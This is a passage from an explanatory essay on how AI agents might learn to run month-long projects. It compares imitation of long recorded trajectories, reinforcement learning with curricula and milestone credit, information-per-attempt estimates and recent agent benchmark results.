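where W is the set of parameters being updated, ℓₜ is the model's −log p penalty for predicting token t, ∇ℓₜ is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η sets the size of each update. After each token, the model shifts slightly so that it would have predicted that token better. It can then draw on what it has read without looking back at it.

Methods usually update only a small part of the model. *MoNe* (2026) describes separate memory modules that change segment by segment while the main model stays fixed. *tttLRM* (2026), which applies the idea to 3D scene reconstruction, explains that the updated parameters compress the text into a memory of fixed size, so the computation needed for each further token stops growing with the length of the record. Early versions updated after as few as 16 tokens, which used the chips very inefficiently, but newer ones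 handle up to a million tokens per update.

A fixed-size memory has to lose some information as the record grows, and it is hard to find out what was lost. A developer can read an agent's notes and see that they never mention the rejected designs, but can't inspect a few million altered parameters that way. The method suits broad familiarity, such as a feel for how a codebase is organised, better than exact facts, such as the wording of an error message. Nobody seems to have shown yet that it helps an agent through weeks of work.

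### When longer examples stop helping

All these methods assume that a model benefits from the later parts of a long trajectory. Dang and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,400 terminal trajectories, cut off at four different lengths. They gave each resulting model eight attempts at every Terminal-Bench task.

| Training examples | Training hours | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times |
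|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 tokens | 10.2 | 78 | 24 | 4 |
| First 8,000 | 21.7 | 97 | 25 | 8 |
| First 12,000 | 35.4 | 111 | 29 | 9 |
| First 16,000 | 50.8 | 110 | 26 | 9 |
| First 8,000, then half of the longer ones to 16,000 | 39.1 | 122 | 28 | 11 |
| First 8,000, then three quarters of the longer ones to 16,000 | not given | 126 | 26 | 14 |

Going from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens clearly helped, partly because the models got better at recovering after something went wrong. Going to 16,000 took 43% more training time but brought no more successes. Successful attempts also became longer, averaging 12.7 rounds instead of 10.8.

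The last two rows show the effect of selection. After training on the first 8,000 tokens of every trajectory, the researchers ranked those that ran to 16,000 tokens by the probability the resulting model assigned to the continuation. They kept the highest-ranked ones for a second round of training.

Selection may have contributed less to the gain than it appears from the table. At 16,000 tokens, the model had 122 successes when the researchers kept the most probable half and 120 when they kept the least probable half, so much of the gain probably came from training in two stages. The ranking mattered more at 12,000 tokens, where the most probable half led to 121 successes and the least probable half to 112.

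Ranking by probability could also be a bad way to choose project records. The most useful moments are those when somebody changes course, and a model trained on the early parts of projects would tend to assign them low probability. Records of these moments, such as the day the engineer gave up on the first design, might be among the first discarded.

To explain the levelling-off, Dang and colleagues derive a bound on how badly a model imitates its teacher over a full trajectory after training on only the first H steps. Leaving out constants and a small term, it is

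excess error ≤ B(H) + c √(C(H) / N)

B(H) is the harm done by never seeing the later steps, and it shrinks as the length H grows. C(H) measures how varied the situations are, and it grows with H because late stages differ more from one another than early ones. The best length is therefore somewhere in the middle, and it depends on N, the number of trajectories.

With only a thousand project records instead of 59,400 trajectories, the second term would be nearly eight times larger, so the best training length might be even shorter. But the bound concerns imitation rather than success at tasks, and the experiments used a small model and stopped at 16,000 tokens. They provide little evidence of where the gains would level off for a frontier model, and KLong's student benefited from trajectories that were too long for its context window.

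### Whether a month has to be one sequence

People don't remember the past month word for word. On day 9 the engineer needed to know that the first design lost text, why it did, and that phones were now the priority. A hundred words would cover that. The engineer also needed the current code and a rough memory of the rest.

Working from such a state may also reduce the number of examples a model needs. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* cites a result by Yuan and Xie (2026) that RL on compact states instead of full histories can reduce that number exponentially. For example, a project with 20 yes-or-no choices has over a million possible histories, but many of them end with the same code, goal and open problems. A model given only the state can apply what it learned from one history to all the others that lead to the same state. This requires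 the state to include everything that matters for what comes next, which nobody can be sure of on a real project.

A developer could therefore split each record into segments and begin each segment with the notes the team had at that point. With 32,000-token segments, a thousand month-long transcripts would yield about 60,000 examples, which an ordinary fine-tuning run could easily handle. Dang and colleagues trained on almost exactly that number.

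This would make the notes as important as the recording. They would need to be written at the time, because later notes would bring back hindsight. Kim's recall sessions would produce something close to notes written at the time, but code histories and most company archives would not.

Cutting the record also separates decisions from their results. The stretch from day 2 shows a sensible engineer picking the quickest design, and nothing in it suggests that this was a mistake. To decide how strongly the model should imitate that stretch, the developer would have to trace the failure on day 7 back to the choice of design. This takes judgment, but a developer with the complete record can do it, and the model being trained would never have to read the whole month.

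Some knowledge may not fit into notes. Few people would write down a small hint, of the kind the Google Docs engineer described, before they knew what it meant. To find out how much this matters, a developer could train one model on whole projects of up to a million tokens and another on the same projects split into stretches with notes. Summaries did better in the closest comparison so far, in *CompactionRL*, but the tasks were bug fixes that fit into 160,000 tokens, where few hints have time to build up.

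## Whether reinforcement learning makes recorded projects unnecessary

Collecting project records only makes sense if a model needs examples of long projects to learn how to run one. Reinforcement learning requires only a task to practise on and a score. If a model can learn this way when to drop a failing design, nobody has to record an engineer doing it.

### Learning without demonstrations

The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017. It learned the board game Go without any human games, by playing millions of games against itself and adjusting towards the moves that led to wins. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had learned partly from human games.

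In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported something similar with a language model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason about maths problems from scores on its answers, without first copying worked solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. But DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model on trillions of tokens of text, which must have included many maths problems worked through by people.

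Go suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A computer can play many games quickly, and the rules determine who won. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because every game has a winner even when both sides play terribly. By contrast, an agent that is bad at running projects may fail every time.

### Whether short tasks teach longer ones

Developers could avoid practice on month-long projects if skill at short tasks carried over. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is then

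H = ln s / ln p

as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out. With s at 50%, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases that number tenfold, so small improvements on single steps could make much longer tasks possible.

But accuracy doesn't stay constant. In a test that required no planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, models made more mistakes later on, and larger models were no more resistant to this effect.

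Qwen3 models that reason before answering, a skill they acquired partly through RL, didn't continue a pattern of their own mistakes even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may therefore help agents with one of their weaknesses on long tasks. RL may not be the only cause, because the models also couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers supplied the plan, so the experiment can't show whether RL teaches a model to make one.

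Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built longer tasks in *h1* by linking school maths problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. They scored only the final answer. In one chain, the model works out a babysitter's pay, uses it to set the price of a wallet, and then uses the money still needed for the wallet as the number of pages in a letter. Training started with single problems and lengthened the chains one problem at a time, up to five. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

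| Training | Single problems | Chains of 2 | Chains of 3 | Chains of 5 | Chains of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| All lengths mixed together | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Extra practice on single problems barely helped the model solve chains. If errors were independent, the untrained model would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains (0.828²), but it solved only 35%. Carrying results forward therefore seems to be a separate skill, which the model learned only by practising on chains. But it needed no demonstrations of that skill, and the chains were built entirely from existing short problems.

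The gains also spread to other kinds of problem. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic puzzles and from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024, though it fell slightly on geometry. In another experiment, a model trained on fewer long chains and more short ones needed more compute to reach about the same accuracy as one trained on equal numbers of each. Extra compute can therefore partly make up for a shortage of long tasks.

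Training on mixed lengths made the model much worse at chains it had practised on, so something may have gone wrong in that run. The benefit of training in order of length may therefore be smaller than the table shows.

A chain also lists all its problems in advance, so the model never has to choose what to do next, and nothing it learns in the fourth problem gives it a reason to rethink the first. Chains therefore give the model practice at remembering on day 9 of a project what happened on day 2, but not at deciding on day 7 to abandon a design.

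### The arithmetic of a twenty-day project

Training on chains of five alone didn't work because the model hardly ever solved one. A long project could be far worse. Suppose a project takes 20 days, each day's work succeeds half the time independently of the others, and one bad day ruins everything. The chance of success is

0.5^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million.

GRPO, a common form of RL, compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces or discourages each one according to its advantage,

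A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. (A tiny number added to σ avoids dividing by zero.) If every attempt fails, r and r̄ are both zero, so A is zero throughout the group. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the model then learns nothing from its scores on exactly the problems it most needs to learn from. With groups of 64, a developer would need about 16,000 groups to expect one success on the 20-day project.

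The result depends heavily on how reliable the model already is.

| Chance that one day's work succeeds | Chance that all 20 days succeed | Chance of any success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 52% |
| 90% | 12% | over 99.9% |

For self-contained software projects, the best agents are probably near the bottom of this table. By the simplest version of METR's formula, an agent with a 40-hour time horizon would complete a 160-hour task about one time in five, so a group of 64 attempts would include about 13 successes. The shortage of successes is mostly over for such projects, but it remains serious for work that agents do badly.

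Success also doesn't show which of the model's thousands of actions were good. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) explains that the same action can lead to different final scores depending on what follows, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In the note-taking project, an agent might make a good choice on day 1, merging, and then fail because of a bug on day 14. Training would discourage both the choice and the bug. These errors average out over enough attempts, but each attempt at a long project takes a lot of time and compute.

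### Partial credit, easier tasks first and second chances

A grader that checked each day's work would help a great deal. In the 20-day example, about 32 of 64 attempts would pass day 1, 16 would also pass day 2, and one would get through the first six days. Training could then improve performance on the early days first and on later days afterwards.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) tested giving credit for milestones in several simulations, including one of household chores. With ordinary scoring, between 39% and 47% of attempts at the chores partly succeeded but scored zero, like complete failures. Milestone credit raised the share of attempts the model could learn from to 82.0%, up from 23.7%, and helped most on the longest tasks.

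However, somebody has to know which milestones to reward. On the note-taking project, a milestone for a working version would have rewarded the first design, which the engineer later deleted.

Another approach is to start with easier tasks, as Motwani and colleagues did. In their mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with task length if training starts with full-length tasks. If the AI model masters each step before training adds another, the number grows only in proportion to the length. To have a 50% chance of completing a 20-day project, the AI model would need to succeed at each day's work about 96.6% of the time before moving on to the next (0.966^20 ≈ 0.5). This assumes that it doesn't forget earlier steps and that the project has shorter versions to practise on.

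Such versions are easy to find for puzzles. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) trained a model to solve Sudoku puzzles from pictures, using a solver to calculate each puzzle's difficulty. Ordinary RL after fine-tuning improved the model on easy and medium puzzles, but it still struggled with hard ones. It did better when it was continually given puzzles at the edge of its ability. Nobody can calculate the difficulty of a software project this way, and stopping a month-long project after five days doesn't produce a complete five-day project.

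A developer could instead start the agent near the end of a project and gradually move the starting point earlier. This requires saved copies of half-finished work, which version histories can supply. So even a method that needs no demonstrations may benefit from partial records.

The project is also more likely to succeed if the agent can redo failed days. With one retry per day, a day's chance of success rises from 50% to 75%, and the project's chance rises to about one in 300. With two retries, the project's chance reaches 7%. These figures assume that the agent notices each failure straight away. A failed test would make that easy, but the engineer on the note-taking project took five days to discover that the design was wrong.

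### The number of actions

Long tasks can be hard to train on even when every step is easy. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that follow the same rules and need the same reasoning but take different numbers of actions. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make RL training severely unstable.

According to a plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, two changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour, and web navigation. One let the agent bundle several steps into a single action, and the other divided the goal into subgoals. Agents trained this way could also often handle longer versions of these tasks than they had practised on.

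Results from imitation are less encouraging. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned to complete every four-step task by copying examples, but completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. Even when given all the correct earlier steps, it chose the right next action in the 16-step tasks only about half the time. Training directly on longer tasks fixed much of this failure.

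Coding agents already bundle their steps when they write whole files at once, as in the RepoFactory projects. RL on such projects may therefore be much easier than you would expect from how long they take humans. But bundling steps doesn't shorten the wait for users' reactions, so an agent can practise responding to real complaints only as fast as people make them.

### One bit per attempt

Even when an attempt succeeds, the score contains very little information. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that RL on long tasks gives a model less than one bit of information per million tokens it generates.

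In pre-training, the model predicts every token. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that each provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training. In RL, a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for the whole attempt. METR allowed o3, an OpenAI model, about 16 million tokens of input and output for each task in one of its test suites. Ord guesses that about a million of them were output.

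A score provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. In general it provides

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the chance of success. For the project that succeeds once in a million attempts, this comes to about 0.00002 bits, so the model would need around 50,000 attempts to gain one bit.

Ord gives several reasons to treat these figures with caution. They are upper limits, since a model may not learn everything available to it in either kind of training. Scores for partial success could carry more information than a pass or fail result, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from one. Some bits are also far more useful than others. Knowing whether a task succeeded nearly always helps, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment seldom does. Labs don't usually publish the length of their training attempts, so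 he had to infer it.

At 3 bits per token, the transcript of a month's work would hold almost 6 million bits, while the score on an RL attempt provides at most one. But most of those 6 million bits concern how people phrased things, and something more valuable, such as the decision to abandon the first design, might account for only a few. The transcript also shows what the engineer did instead, which an agent that keeps failing might never discover.

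Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. A DeepMind agent was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child, and RL training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects models to improve most on the work labs choose for practice. If he is right, RL could produce agents that run software projects well but can't organise a clinical trial. The gains on logic puzzles in *h1* suggest that skills can transfer more broadly, though those puzzles also have short, checkable answers.

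### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens old ones

RL might also be limited to skills the model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given many. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts.

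The researchers read samples of the successful answers and found that most contained sound reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain this result. They concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while some rarer solutions disappeared. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did enable models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. If the same applies to long projects, RL could only strengthen project skills that models had learned in pre-training, and the lack of recorded projects would matter a great deal.

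Several later experiments found exceptions. In *h1*, the model trained on gradually longer chains solved more chains of six to eight problems than the original model, even when both had 128 attempts.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small agent to search for information. The hardest questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 at least once, the RL-trained model solved 81, and a model trained to imitate expert trajectories for the same training problems solved 73.

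The RL-trained model solved five questions that the original model did not and failed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that it beat imitation is stronger, since nine questions were solved only by the RL-trained model and one only by the model trained to imitate expert trajectories. However, the researchers had constructed those trajectories from notes saying which paragraphs held the answer, so the examples went straight to the right paragraphs. This is a common fault of trajectories built from a known answer, and records with real wrong turns might have worked better.

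Cai and colleagues combined imitation with RL. In each of three rounds, they gave a model up to 256 attempts at every problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They selected 20 of these, trained the model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then used ordinary RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. The process needed only about 60 worked solutions.

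This result is promising for project records because it suggests that a few demonstrations of things a model can't yet do might be enough to get RL started. Liu and colleagues also used imitation before RL when they trained KLong to reproduce research papers. But Cai and colleagues' experiments used maths questions with a single right answer. A developer would find it harder to identify 20 moments just beyond a model's ability in a project than among such questions.

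### Adding a few long examples

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether models need long examples. Companies keep the training data of existing models secret, so the researchers, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, pre-trained their own small models. The models played a crafting game in which they combined ingredients according to recipes to make a target item. Short tasks took up to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more.

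The researchers trained each model on a different mixture of tasks for the same number of steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training data | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the short tasks | 93.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Also 5% of the middle tasks | 93.8 | 51.9 | 1.3 |
| Also half of the middle tasks | 93.8 | 54.6 | 1.5 |
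| Also all the middle tasks and 5% of the long ones | 91.3 | 47.3 | 11.5 |
| Also all the middle tasks and half of the long ones | 98.5 | 90.0 | 78.5 |

The model trained only on short tasks almost never completed longer ones, although it had learned the individual recipes. Training on a small number of medium-length tasks helped a lot with medium-length tasks but barely helped with long ones. Training on 5% of the long tasks gave the model only a modest initial ability to complete them.

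The exact percentages are unreliable. A model trained on all the short and middle tasks succeeded in 87.7% of its attempts at middle tasks, but after the researchers added 5% of the long tasks to the training data, the figure was 41.6%. A few extra examples shouldn't reduce the success rate that much, so results probably vary a lot between training runs. The general pattern still seems clear because the differences are so large.

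A computer generated all the training examples, so the experiment is evidence that models need long examples, but not that those examples must record people's work. The training data also contained only descriptions of the game. A frontier model's training data includes many accounts of people planning, so the model may need fewer long examples or none.

In another comparison, models' success rate on long tasks was 45.8 percentage points higher when the examples included reasoning about the recipes as well as actions. Like SERA's result with the teacher's reasoning deleted, this is a reason to expect records with explanations to be more useful than records without them.

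Men and colleagues then tested how far RL could make up for poor training data. They pre-trained models on different mixtures of good and careless play before training them further on one of the game's three settings. The table gives the average percentage success rate across all lengths and settings. For the results in the last column, a teacher model judged every token of the student's own attempts, much as the expert does in DAgger.

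| Careless examples in pre-training | No further training | RL on short tasks | RL on long tasks | Teacher's feedback on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Half | 26.1 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| Two thirds | 15.2 | 22.6 | 13.6 | 33.8 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) added nothing when the model had learned only from good examples, but it helped when half the examples were careless. When two thirds were careless, the model never succeeded at long tasks before RL, and practising on them made it slightly worse overall. Detailed feedback still worked, but it requires a teacher that can already do the task.

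Records of real projects are full of mistakes, but these can differ from the careless play in this game, which meant combining ingredients without any plan. The engineer who blamed the laptops' clocks on day 7, for example, had a sensible reason and corrected the mistake that day. The experiment can't show whether copying mistakes like that does similar harm to copying careless play.

Men and colleagues also question the use of pass@k to judge whether RL teaches new abilities. On long tasks, the measure can't distinguish a missing skill from an unreliable one. A model may have every skill it needs and still fail every attempt because it rarely gets all the steps right in the same attempt. The agent in the 20-day example would almost certainly fail 256 times in a row, although it can do each day's work half the time. If RL then made it succeed, the pass@k results would suggest that RL had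 taught it something new.

### What agents had achieved by late 2026

These experiments used small models and simple tasks. Frontier agents have done far more impressive work, but under conditions that nobody outside the labs can examine.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Claude could not have learned from a demonstration of this project, because nobody had completed it before.

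But mathematics in Lean is close to ideal for RL. The goal never changes, and the computer can check each intermediate result as well as the whole proof, so an agent can get partial credit throughout. Alpöge also guided the approach until near the end, so the agent didn't run the entire project by itself.

The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to ordinary work. It gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Agents are therefore also improving on tasks without automatic graders, although a freelance project usually begins with a written brief and doesn't include weeks of meetings that might change it.

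These results can't be credited to RL alone. Labs have also spent heavily on training environments, paid professionals to produce examples, and trained on logs of their products in use. They may also own undisclosed records of long projects. Anthropic hasn't published what went into Fable 5.2, so its score is equally consistent with RL having replaced demonstrations and with Anthropic having bought many of them.

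The results do count against the view that a shortage of public records sets a low limit on what agents can do. Whatever Anthropic used was enough for a large improvement within about a year. To find out what RL contributed, a lab would have to train two copies of a model on the same RL tasks and leave all long demonstrations out of one copy's data. Men and colleagues could do this in a crafting game because they controlled everything their models read. A frontier lab could do something similar at greater expense, but none seems to have published such a comparison.

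### Learning from far fewer examples

Future models might need few recorded projects and little practice. Forethought expects that AI systems which take over AI research will develop algorithms that learn a job from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer.

Forethought argues that an algorithm invented inside a data centre could still work on real jobs, and that people who doubt this confuse trained models with the algorithms that train them. AlphaZero, for example, is an algorithm that can learn either chess or Go, although a network that has learned chess is useless at Go. Researchers designed the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people do string theory using an ability to learn that evolved for life on the savannah.

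Forethought sees four possible routes to such learning: better training algorithms, learning within the context window, practice on synthetic data, and an entirely new approach. It considers learning in context promising because models already learn much more efficiently that way, but thinks this would probably require models to carry forward internal "thoughts" that aren't written in words. It is less sure about training from scratch, because it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models this way has improved over time.

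People show that efficient learning is possible, but the Google Docs engineer's experience suggests that even they don't learn to run large projects from nothing. A model that learned as efficiently would still need a few long projects, either recorded ones or ones it did itself, but a few would be much easier to get than 10,000.

The argument also assumes that AI can take over AI research using today's inefficient methods, before these algorithms exist. Forethought expects the first AI systems that match human researchers overall to remain worse than people at learning from few examples, and to rely on the enormous amount that people have written about current techniques. No such body of writing will exist for new techniques that those systems invent, so they may understand their own inventions less well.

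AI research consists of long projects in which researchers choose questions, wait for experiments and decide when to abandon an idea. A shortage of records of such projects could therefore slow the work that is supposed to make them unnecessary, and Forethought accepts that a lack of data could delay it. AI labs can at least record their own researchers and test an agent's ideas by running the experiments.
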